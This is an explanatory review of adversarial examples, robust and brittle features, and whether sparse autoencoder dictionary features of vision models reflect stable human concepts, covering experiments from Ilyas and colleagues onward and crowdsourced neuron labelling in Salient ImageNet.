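# Whether sparse dictionary features of vision models are robust or brittle concepts

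## Robust patterns, brittle patterns and dictionary features defined

A vision model turns an image into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, before it produces an output. These intermediate numbers, called activations, are hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Dictionary learning methods rewrite activations as sums of simpler parts. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of many. A dictionary feature is one of these SAE units, together with the direction it adds in activation space when active. Researchers usually name a feature after what the images that activate it most strongly have in common, such as dog ears, brickwork or landing gear.

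Research on the security of image classifiers is a reason to be careful with those names. Classifiers also rely on patterns that predict the right label very well on ordinary photographs but mean nothing to a person, and that vanish or reverse when someone alters the image by an amount too small to notice. If a model computes such patterns, its activations carry them, and a dictionary learned from the activations could contain them too. The experiments that test whether it does use definitions from both fields.

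### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that a person still gives it the same label, but the model gives it a different one. The famous case is a photograph of a panda, which appears in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, labels the original correctly but labels it a gibbon, with high confidence, after a change that people cannot see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made the altered image in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) by moving pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

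Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), starts from the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the answer worse. The attacker changes every pixel by the same amount, epsilon ($\epsilon$), in the direction that raises the loss. That amount is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attack may make to the image, measured in a stated norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the budget caps each pixel's change separately. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, it caps the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, so an attacker may change a few pixels a lot and leave the rest alone. Budgets are often given in 255ths because 8-bit images store whole numbers from 0 to 255.

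One big step is a crude way to climb. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard multi-step attack, takes many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

$x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the budget allows, and the projection $\Pi$ moves an image whose change falls outside this set to the nearest allowed image. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the projection clips each pixel to within the budget of its original value. For example, if a pixel starts at 120 with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, four upward steps bring it to 128. A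 fifth would bring it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. If the sign of the gradient flips between steps, the pixel's value starts moving in the other direction, which cannot happen in the one-step method. Attackers usually begin from a random point inside the budget.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst allowed change. Mądry and colleagues argued that it comes close, at least among attacks that use gradients. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Still, a feature that survives PGD may fail under a worse allowed change that the attack didn't find.

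Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images so that it resists attacks of a given budget. Formally, it looks for the weights that minimise the loss after the worst change:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against a PGD attack with seven steps of size 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. The network correctly labelled 87.3% of clean test images, 56.1% of images attacked with FGSM and 45.8% of images attacked with 20 steps of PGD. A wide network of this kind reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training.

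Nine years of work have raised accuracy under attack without closing the gap. The usual test is now AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that needs no hand tuning. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of the benchmark RobustBench. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with accuracies under attack from 43.21% to 70.69%. In *VanillaBench* (2026), no robust model at that budget beat an ordinary model of the same architecture on clean images, and the gap for directly matched pairs was 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points. One explanation for this persistent gap in clean accuracy is that robust models have to give up patterns that help on clean images.

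### Useful, robust and brittle

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made that explanation precise. They define a feature very broadly, as any function $f$ from an image to a number, shifted and scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. How furry an animal looks would count. So would any weighted sum of pixels, however strange. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, the usefulness of a feature is the average of label times feature:

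$$\text{usefulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,y\, f(x)\,\big].$$

The scaling caps this at 1. Robust usefulness is the same average after the worst change within the budget:

$$\text{robust usefulness} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big].$$

A robust feature keeps a positive value here, so it still predicts the label under attack. A brittle feature has clearly positive usefulness on clean images but no positive robust usefulness. (The literature's word is "non-robust".)

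For a feature that is just a weighted sum of pixels, $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$ plus a constant, the worst change is easy to work out. Adding $\delta$ to the image changes $f$ by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. To do the most damage, the attacker moves each pixel by the full $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight (for label $+1$) or along it (for label $-1$). Every pixel then contributes a loss of $\epsilon|w_i|$, and so

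$$\text{robust usefulness} = \text{usefulness} - \epsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

This is the per-pixel case of a formula that *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives for linear features under any norm.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attack can change each pixel by up to 8/255, about 0.031. A coarse feature has usefulness 0.8, and its absolute weights sum to 10. The attack lowers its usefulness by $10\times 0.031\approx 0.31$, to about 0.49. A fine feature has usefulness 0.9, and its absolute weights sum to 60. The attack lowers its usefulness by about 1.88, to about −0.98. The fine feature is useful but brittle, because it is the better predictor on clean photographs but points firmly to the wrong class under attack.

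Whether a feature counts as robust or brittle depends on the budget $\epsilon$, so calling a feature brittle is incomplete without giving the budget. The fine feature stays positive as long as $\epsilon$ is below $0.9/60=0.015$, a little under 4/255, and the coarse one stays positive up to about 20/255.

The fine feature's weights can all be small. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so weights that sum to 60 average about 0.02 each. Goodfellow and colleagues made this point about linear models in general: with $n$ inputs and an average absolute weight $m$, the attack can shift the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$. Scaling features to variance 1 helps explain the large sums. Overall brightness varies a lot between photographs, so a brightness feature reaches variance 1 with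 small weights, whereas a faint, fine-grained texture varies little and needs larger ones. Because the texture is faint, an attacker can add it at many times its natural strength and stay within the budget.

In a real example, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression (a weighted sum of pixels followed by a threshold) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of attacked ones. The attack budget was large, 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1, but people can still read such digits easily. The attack pattern is the sign of the model's weights, and to a person it looks unrelated to 3s and 7s.

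Ordinary training does not discourage a classifier from using such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues point out that the usual classification loss depends only on how well the features predict the label, so a classifier will use any useful feature it can compute, robust or not. A classifier that adds the coarse and fine features from the example averages 1.7 on clean images. If the two features' weights sit on different pixels, one attack can reduce both by the full amount, and the average drops to about −0.5. The fine feature makes the total negative even though the coarse feature is robust. Only the adversarial loss, with its inner maximum, penalises the classifier for relying on the fine feature. Ilyas and colleagues tested this account by building training sets in which only brittle patterns predict the label.

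Goh found a flaw in the definition. A combination of a robust, useful feature and a fragile one that predicts nothing can count as useful and brittle, even though everything predictive in it is robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this but argue that their experiments rule it out for the patterns they studied. The flaw matters more for dictionary features. A unit that tracks dog ears faithfully but also picks up some fragile noise would fail the robustness test just as a meaningless pattern would, so a failed test alone is not enough to distinguish them.

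### How a sparse autoencoder is built and trained

Vision transformers, the models in many of these studies, cut an image into square patches and compute a separate activation vector for each. Call one such vector $a$, with $d$ numbers in it. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use, an encoder turns $a$ into a longer vector $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $a$:

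$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what training adjusts, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry $z_k$ is the activation of one dictionary feature, and column $k$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. So the decoder describes the activation vector as a sum of directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. There are many more features than dimensions. Stevens and colleagues used 24,576. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, expanded vectors of 768 numbers into 8,192 features. (A model can itself store more features than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition.)

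Without a further constraint an autoencoder this wide could copy its input and reveal nothing. The constraint is sparsity: only a few features may be active at once. L0 is the number of dictionary features active on an input. L0 only changes in whole jumps, so gradient-based training cannot reduce it directly, and the older recipe penalises the L1 norm instead, which is the sum of the activations:

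$$\mathcal{L} = \|a-\hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1.$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. The penalty also makes the strength of every active feature too low. Suppose only one feature should be active, with true strength $c$ and a direction of length 1. The loss is then $(c-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is smallest at $z=c-\lambda/2$ rather than at $c$. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this shrinkage in a toy model whose true features are known. Re-fitting the strengths of the active features raised them by 22.5% in an SAE with an L1 penalty and left them practically unchanged in a TopK SAE.

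TopK is the main alternative. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) drop the penalty and have the encoder keep only the $k$ largest activations, setting the rest to zero. The loss is then reconstruction error alone (plus, in practice, a small term for units that have stopped firing), and the researcher sets L0 by choosing $k$. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) used a $k$ of 8, 16 or 32 for its ImageNet classifiers.

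Training therefore rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features. The loss does not use labels, attacked images or human judgements, so it does not favour features that predict labels, are robust or are meaningful to people. Whether a pattern enters the dictionary depends on how much squared error it removes for each unit it keeps active. A brittle pattern that strongly changes the activations on a small share of images can therefore qualify, just as a dog's ear can.

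That doesn't prove that SAEs learn brittle patterns. The shortest description of what a vision model computes may use objects and parts that people have words for, and this hope is a large part of why people train SAEs. But a low loss can't confirm it. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could reconstruct perfectly and have no interesting structure. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about the conditions that researchers usually optimise: many features, few of them active, and directions nearly at right angles. They argue that these conditions may be necessary for a dictionary of human concepts but are not sufficient.

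### Three questions to ask of a dictionary feature

Since $z_k$ maps an image to a number, the definitions of usefulness and robust usefulness apply to it directly once it is shifted and scaled. They don't cover everything one would want to know about a feature, and it is easy to assume that a feature with one good property also has another, so three questions need separate answers.

People usually name what a feature responds to by looking at its top-activating images, which can mislead. Stevens and colleagues found a feature of the vision model DINOv2 that fired on their pictures of Brazil, but its top-activating images in ImageNet were of lamps. The place where a feature fires can also mislead, because a transformer mixes information across the whole image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a "despair" feature of CLIP,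 a model trained to match images with captions. The feature was most active on a patch of background floor, but spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture caused the activation. Han, Kim and Kwak inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. In layer 22, the worst layer, about 14% had this kind of mismatch.

A feature's activation is stable if no change within the budget moves $z_k$ much. Testing this requires a feature attack, which changes an image to drive one chosen feature up or down. PGD can be used for this by replacing the loss with the feature's activation. A stable feature is not necessarily robustly useful, since it may not predict the label. A feature can also be unstable even when the underlying model is stable. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied language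 models, where a small change means replacing or adding one token (a word or piece of a word). Such changes could switch chosen dictionary features on or off while the model's own activations barely moved. One possible reason is that a tiny shift in the encoder's input can abruptly change its output. Under TopK, for example, it can push one feature out of the top $k$ and let another in. Their result is about text, so images need to be tested separately.

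Does the model's output depend on it? For this somebody has to intervene. Stevens and colleagues encode the activation, reconstruct it and keep the reconstruction error $a-\hat a$. They then change $z_k$ to $z_k'$, decode, add the error back and run the rest of the model. The error cancels, and the edited activation is

$$a' = a + (z_k'-z_k)\,d_k,$$

where $d_k$ is the feature's direction. Any difference in the output therefore comes from that one feature and not from flaws in the SAE.

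A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. Sharma trained a classifier to tell 70 families of aircraft apart and picked eight dictionary features with recognisable themes, among them landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. Setting any one of them to zero across the whole image never changed a prediction, and lowered the score of the correct class by 0.098 on average. Blurring the part of the image where the feature fired, together with its surroundings, lowered that score by 4.5 and changed 22% of predictions, whereas blurring a random region of the same size changed 4.5%. The features can be roughly named, although some of the landing-gear examples are engines, and they fire on regions that matter to the classifier, but its output hardly depends on any one of them. I would not read this as proof that the classifier ignores landing gear, because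 if several features carry the same evidence, removing one leaves the others in place. Eight hand-picked features from one network are also a small sample.

A dictionary feature can have the correct direction and still not fire when the true feature is present. In Bal's toy model, this was the case for 2 of the 22 true features that a well-trained SAE had apparently recovered. The matching dictionary feature never fired when the true one was present, so removing it did nothing. In a degraded SAE the count was 17 of 22. Some of these silent features still moved the output strongly when Bal added their direction to the activations, so removing a feature and adding it can give different results about whether the output depends on it.

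The weights of the 3-versus-7 classifier fail in the opposite way. The classifier's output depends on them completely, but nobody can say what they depict, and a bounded change to the image reverses the output. The weights are a clear example of this pattern, although they aren't an SAE feature.

The most important case for interpreting dictionaries is a feature with a good name but an unstable activation. For example, the fifty images that activate a feature most strongly might all show zebras, tigers and deckchairs. "Stripes" is a fair name for it on ordinary photographs. But if an attacker can make it fire on a plain white wall by changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, the feature also responds to something that was not in those fifty images.

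## Training classifiers on brittle patterns alone

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether ordinary classifiers use brittle patterns by changing the training images but not the training method. If brittle patterns help classify ordinary photographs, a classifier that can learn only from these patterns should still label such photographs well. A classifier trained on images without useful brittle patterns should resist attacks even without adversarial training. They built a dataset to test each prediction.

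### A dataset that keeps only robust patterns

The robust dataset starts from an adversarially trained network, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 to resist $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.5. The last step of such a network is a weighted sum of the activations in its second-to-last layer, so these activations, written $g(x)$, hold everything the network uses to pick a class. For each training image $x$, the researchers took another training image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent until the network's activations on it nearly matched those on $x$:

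$$\min_{x_r}\;\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2 .$$

The search ran for 1,000 steps with no cap on the total change, and the finished image $x_r$ received the label of $x$.

Suppose $x$ shows a frog and the random starting image shows a truck. The finished image looks like a frog to both the robust network and people. Patterns that the network doesn't use should stay as they were in the truck photograph. Because the starting image is unrelated to the label, those patterns can't help a new classifier. This assumes that gradient descent doesn't change the unused patterns, but Ilyas and colleagues had no way to enforce that.

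They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with $g$ taken from an ordinary network. The control images still look like their starting images, so most look mislabeled to a person.

| Training | Clean images | Attacked, budget 0.25 | Attacked, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
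| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Under attack at the smaller budget, a classifier trained in the ordinary way on the robust dataset kept 48% accuracy, compared with 4.5% for one trained the same way on the original images. Only the training images differed, so at least part of the weakness comes from the data. The control shows that processing the images doesn't by itself make a classifier robust. The classifier trained on the robust dataset is still much less robust than an adversarially trained one, partly because the processed images differ from ordinary photographs. On test images processed the same way, it kept 62.5% accuracy under attack.

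### A dataset whose labels match only the attack

For the second dataset, the researchers trained an ordinary classifier and attacked every training image with PGD. Each attack changed the image in 100 small steps to make the classifier more likely to predict a target class, keeping the total change within an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the largest allowed change is about 0.009 per number, or a little over 2/255. The researchers then labelled each attacked image with its target class.

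The target class is random in one version of the dataset and always the next class in the list in the other, so that every cat is labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". To a person, both versions look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues trained new classifiers on each version and tested them on unmodified images with the correct labels. Accuracy was 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with shifted targets, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%.

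The shifted version is the stronger evidence because its labels contradict what the pictures show. The pictures labelled "deer" show cats, so a classifier that learned from the visible content would call a test cat a deer and score close to zero. To get 43.7% right, the second classifier must have learned from the faint changes that the attack added, and those changes must resemble something in real photographs of deer. If the attack had only exploited a quirk of the first classifier, untouched deer photographs would not contain the pattern, and learning it would not have helped the second classifier.

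The same classifier relied more on the faint pattern than on the visible animal. It scored only 16.2% on the test set with shifted labels, where relying on the animal would have given the right answers. Attacks made with an adversarially trained network reversed this result, giving 5.8% accuracy on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. Small changes to a robust network's input apparently add little that another classifier can use.

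The result has held up outside natural photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target version on five sets of small medical images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Classifiers that learned only from the attacks reached balanced accuracies, which weight every class equally, of 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. They also found that ordinary training has a drawback even without an attacker. On PathMNIST an ordinary model scored 88.55%, compared with 76.08% for an adversarially trained one, but after changes such as blur, noise and compression it scored 24.89%, compared with 45.78%.

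### Whether the signal leaked in another way

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several replies to the experiment, with answers from the original group. Two of the replies offered other explanations of how a classifier could learn from mislabelled images.

A small attack also changes robust features slightly, as Goh pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019). In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) give the example of a feature that is 1 on cats and −1 on dogs, and an attack that can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature averages 0 among images labelled "cat". After the attack, it averages about 0.1 there and −0.1 among images labelled "dog". A classifier can learn from this small but consistent difference. To measure the effect, Goh trained a new linear classifier on only ten features taken from a robust linear classifier.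 It scored 23.5% with random targets and 6.81% with shifted targets, which show no such leak. A good part of the 63.3% may therefore come from robust patterns, and ten linear features give only a lower bound. The medical results also used random targets, so they have the same weakness.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) got a similar effect without an attack. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, then kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, labelled with its wrong predictions. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set. Wallace attributes this to distillation, in which the wrong labels transfer what the first network had learned. For example, if the first network has linked green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse in a meadow as a frog, and the second network can learn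 the link from that mistake.

Engstrom and colleagues accept this description but argue that it supports their view, because the second network could not score well on real photographs unless the features passed on to it were useful there. In the shifted dataset, the labels depend only on each image's true class, so they cannot pass on information about the first network's behavior in the way Wallace describes. Whatever the second network learns about the first must come from the altered pixels.

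### Attacks that teach nothing

Other attacks really do exploit quirks. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built some by adding a second aim to PGD. The usual step moves the image towards the target class $t$ according to the attacked classifier $f$. Nakkiran's step also keeps the image in its true class $y$ according to ten other classifiers $f_i$, which differ from $f$ only in their random starting weights:

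$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{k}-\alpha\big(\nabla_x L(f,x^{k},t)+\mathbb{E}_i[\nabla_x L(f_i,x^{k},y)]\big)\Big).$$

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, images from ordinary PGD fooled the attacked classifier 99.6% of the time and a freshly trained one 52.1% of the time. Images from Nakkiran's attack fooled the attacked classifier 98.6% of the time and the new one 0.8% of the time. He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A new classifier trained on ordinary PGD images reached 23.7% accuracy on the true labels. One trained on images from his attack reached 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so it had learned the shifted labels, such as deer for cats.

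Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile even when the data contain no brittle pattern. The task was to tell all-white images (every pixel near 1) from all-black ones (every pixel near −1), with a little pixel noise and 10% of the training examples mislabeled. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. A ResNet-18 was robust after one epoch of training, but once it had fitted the training set almost perfectly, including the mislabeled examples, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its answer on nearly every test image.

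Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful patterns. How the two kinds mix in ordinary attacks remained an open question until recently. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) first repeated the earlier experiments on CIFAR-10. New classifiers trained on ordinary attacks reached 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with shifted ones, while those trained on Nakkiran-style attacks reached 11.3% and 7.8%. They then trained four more copies of an attacked network from new random starts and measured how far each successful attack moved the copies' average output. On this scale, 1 is the typical distance between clean images of the two classes involved, and a value near 0 means that the attack barely changes the copies' output.

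For an ordinary network, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 at a budget of 1/255, compared with 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So the smallest attacks mostly exploit quirks of one network, whereas PGD at the usual budget of 8/255 almost always changes patterns that the copies also use. These percentages may undercount the quirks, because copies with the same architecture and training recipe could share some, and all shared patterns are counted as coming from the data.

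### Brittle patterns as parts of meaningful ones

Brittle patterns that carry real signal may still be related to human concepts. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) distinguish two possibilities. A brittle feature might respond to a dataset artefact unrelated to the visible object, or to a small piece of the object, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Such a piece predicts "dog" well, but it is so slight that an attacker can add or erase it within the perturbation budget, and in isolation it may look like noise. They call features of the second kind entangled with robust ones.

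To look for entanglement, they trained classifiers on attacked and relabelled images, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and tested them on images processed to keep only the patterns a robust network uses. If brittle features respond only to artefacts, these classifiers should do no better than guessing. With random targets, the CIFAR-10 classifier scored between about 21.4% and 23.3% on test sets built from networks of varying robustness, but leaked robust features could explain that. With shifted targets, leaked robust features favour the wrong class, so a classifier without entangled features should score below the 10% expected from guessing. The trained classifier scored between 11.1% and 14.3%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, it scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, where guessing gives 11.1%.

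The margin is small on CIFAR-10 and more convincing on ImageNet. In both cases the entangled features recover only part of the classifier's performance on ordinary test images (21.9% on CIFAR-10 and 38.3% on the ImageNet version), so the experiment does not rule out that artefacts also contribute.

The robust dataset has since provided better evidence for entanglement. When Crawford and colleagues trained an ordinary network on their own version of it, the network kept 42.2% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 had almost no effect on retrained copies of the network, so quirks of the individual network don't explain the collapse. The network had again learned brittle patterns, this time from images that were supposed to contain none. Crawford and colleagues conclude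 that robust patterns contain useful brittle ones. For example, when an image of a frog keeps only what a robust model uses, an ordinary network can still rely on some fine detail of the frog.

A study of ordinary mistakes gives similar evidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, collected the clean ImageNet validation images that a robust ResNet-50 labels correctly and an ordinary one gets wrong, 2,140 out of 50,000. Filtering out fine detail let the ordinary network label 31.8% of them correctly. Some recovery is unsurprising, because the network had got every image in the set wrong and its score could only rise. In a more informative test, they moved the fine detail onto the coarse structure of other images, which both networks had labelled correctly. The wrong label transferred in just 0.17% of pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the fine detail being a free-standing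 artefact that triggers a class wherever it appears. However, the receiving images were easy to classify, which may explain the low rate.

### Learning without labels

All of these classifiers learned from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether brittle patterns also help networks that learn without labels. They tried three kinds of self-supervised training. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to produce similar outputs for two altered views of the same image and different outputs for views of different images. Masked image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images.

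Li and colleagues used supervised networks to build a robust and a brittle version of each dataset, as in the 2019 experiment, and trained networks on both versions using four kinds of training. They then fitted a linear classifier to the learned activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy from the same training on the original images, so a ratio of 1 means no accuracy was lost. On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio across the four kinds of training was 0.791 for robust patterns and 0.307 for brittle ones. Contrastive learning gave 0.791 and 0.433, respectively. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ratio for brittle patterns was 0.645 under supervised training and 0.141 in a diffusion model, where the ratio for robust patterns was 0.861. Li and colleagues conclude that brittle patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training, not real features of the images.

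The experiment is good evidence for a narrower claim, that training without labels tends to skip the patterns that supervised networks exploit. The brittle images look like their starting photographs, and only a faint change matches the label. Supervised training pushes a network to use that change, because nothing else predicts the label. A network that fills in missing patches gets no labels, so it will mostly learn what the photograph visibly shows, which leaves the linear classifier little to work with. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether the patterns are real, since they do predict the labels of untouched photographs.

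Self-supervised networks also have brittle patterns. Li and colleagues started from noise and extracted brittle patterns from a contrastive encoder. A new contrastive encoder trained on these patterns reached 60.02% accuracy, while a supervised network reached 18.71%, a masked-image model 10.09% and a diffusion model 13.66%. Brittle patterns from a masked-image model were much weaker, and a new masked-image model trained on them reached 22.19%.

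An attack's effect also depends on the training objective it targets. An attack on the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, while a direct attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.78%. But a simpler attack, which pushes an encoder's output away from its value on the clean image, lowered accuracy to 33.20%, so the separation between kinds of training is a matter of degree.

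### Predictions for dictionaries

None of these experiments trained a dictionary, so their implications for dictionaries are predictions. These predictions cover two cases, a supervised classifier and a self-supervised encoder such as DINOv2.

If brittle patterns do help predict the class, as Ilyas and colleagues hold, a dictionary trained on a supervised classifier should contain features that predict a class on clean images but whose prediction reverses under a small attack. Switching these features off should lower accuracy on clean images, and an adversarially trained network should have fewer of them. They could still have convincing names, like the "stripes" feature above. This view implies less about DINOv2 because, although the patterns are in the photographs, Engstrom and colleagues say that not every model has to pick them up.

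Entanglement also predicts features with good names and unstable activations, but here the names would be at least partly accurate. The processed test images of Springer and colleagues could be used to distinguish the two cases. A feature that responds to part of a frog should still fire, at least weakly, on an image that keeps only a robust network's frog patterns, whereas a feature that responds to an artefact should not. The same should hold for DINOv2, because noses and whiskers are parts of the animals regardless of the training method. Springer and colleagues also found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scored 79.9% on images built from a slightly robust network and only 58.3% on images built from another ordinary one. Robust features seem to be more widely shared between networks, so features that reappear in the dictionaries of separately trained classifiers should more often be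 robust.

Quirks of the kind Nakkiran exploited should have no dictionary feature of their own in either model. The patterns hardly occur in ordinary photographs, so an SAE trained on such photographs has little reason to spend a unit on them. An attack of this kind should instead cause a larger reconstruction error or an odd mixture of existing features. (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* offers a different mechanism, interference between features that share dimensions.)

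The results of Li and colleagues suggest the sharpest contrast between the two models. A supervised classifier's dictionary should hold many brittle features tied to its labels, and DINOv2's should hold few of them. DINOv2 would still have brittle features that suit its own training objective. Its dictionary should stay fairly stable on images made to fool a supervised classifier and change much more on images made to fool DINOv2. An experiment that used only attacks made for a supervised classifier would therefore make DINOv2's dictionary look more robust than it is. These predictions extrapolate far, because Li and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and DINOv2 is far larger and learned from far more images.

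## People labelling the neurons of an adversarially trained network

If brittle patterns make a vision model hard to understand, a network trained to resist them should be easier to understand. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups studied this by asking people to interpret the neurons of adversarially trained classifiers. This work is no longer current and concerns neurons rather than dictionary features, but it is relevant to dictionaries because it shows how much people can learn from a feature that is stable and easy to name.

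### The labels in Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, wanted to know which visual cues classifiers use for each ImageNet class, and which of those cues belong to the object. They started from a ResNet-50 with adversarial training against $\ell_2$ changes of up to 3. Its second-to-last layer has 2,048 neurons, and the network scores each class with a weighted sum of their activations. That makes it easy to calculate how much neuron $j$ adds to the score of class $i$ on average:

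$$\text{importance}_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\bar r_j(i),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight and $\bar r_j(i)$ is the neuron's mean activation on training images that the network assigns to the class. A neuron with a mean activation of 1.5 and a weight of 0.4 adds 0.6. For each class, Singla and Feizi kept the five neurons with the highest importance. (The measure ignores the other classes, so a neuron that raised every score equally would also rank high, although it would never change a prediction.)

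They did this for 232 classes, chosen from those that ResNet-50s classify best and worst. This gave 1,160 class-neuron pairs but fewer distinct neurons, since some were paired with several classes. Five workers labelled each pair, from a total of 205 on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw the five images of the predicted class that activated the neuron most, a heatmap of where the neuron fired in each, and a version of each image after a feature attack, which exaggerates whatever the neuron responds to. They then decided whether the neuron's focus was part of the main object, a separate object or the background.

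The neuron counted as core for that class if most workers chose the main object, and as spurious if most chose one of the other answers. A core feature is part of what defines the object, whereas a spurious one tends to appear alongside it. At first, Singla and Feizi described spurious features as those one could remove without changing the label, but this led workers to mark the limbs of dogs as spurious, because a dog is recognisable without them.

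The workers judged 1,000 pairs core (86%) and 160 spurious (14%). Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one spurious neuron, and for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt" all five were spurious. To check that the spurious labels applied to more than five images, Singla and Feizi took the 65 images of each class with the highest activation, about 5% of the class, and showed workers the top five and bottom five of these. For 152 of the 160 spurious pairs, most workers said the heatmaps focused on the same thing in both groups.

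The form offered only three answers, none for a pattern that made no sense, so the 86% doesn't measure the share of neurons that people understood. A neuron that responded to something meaningless on a bird's wing would still have counted as core.

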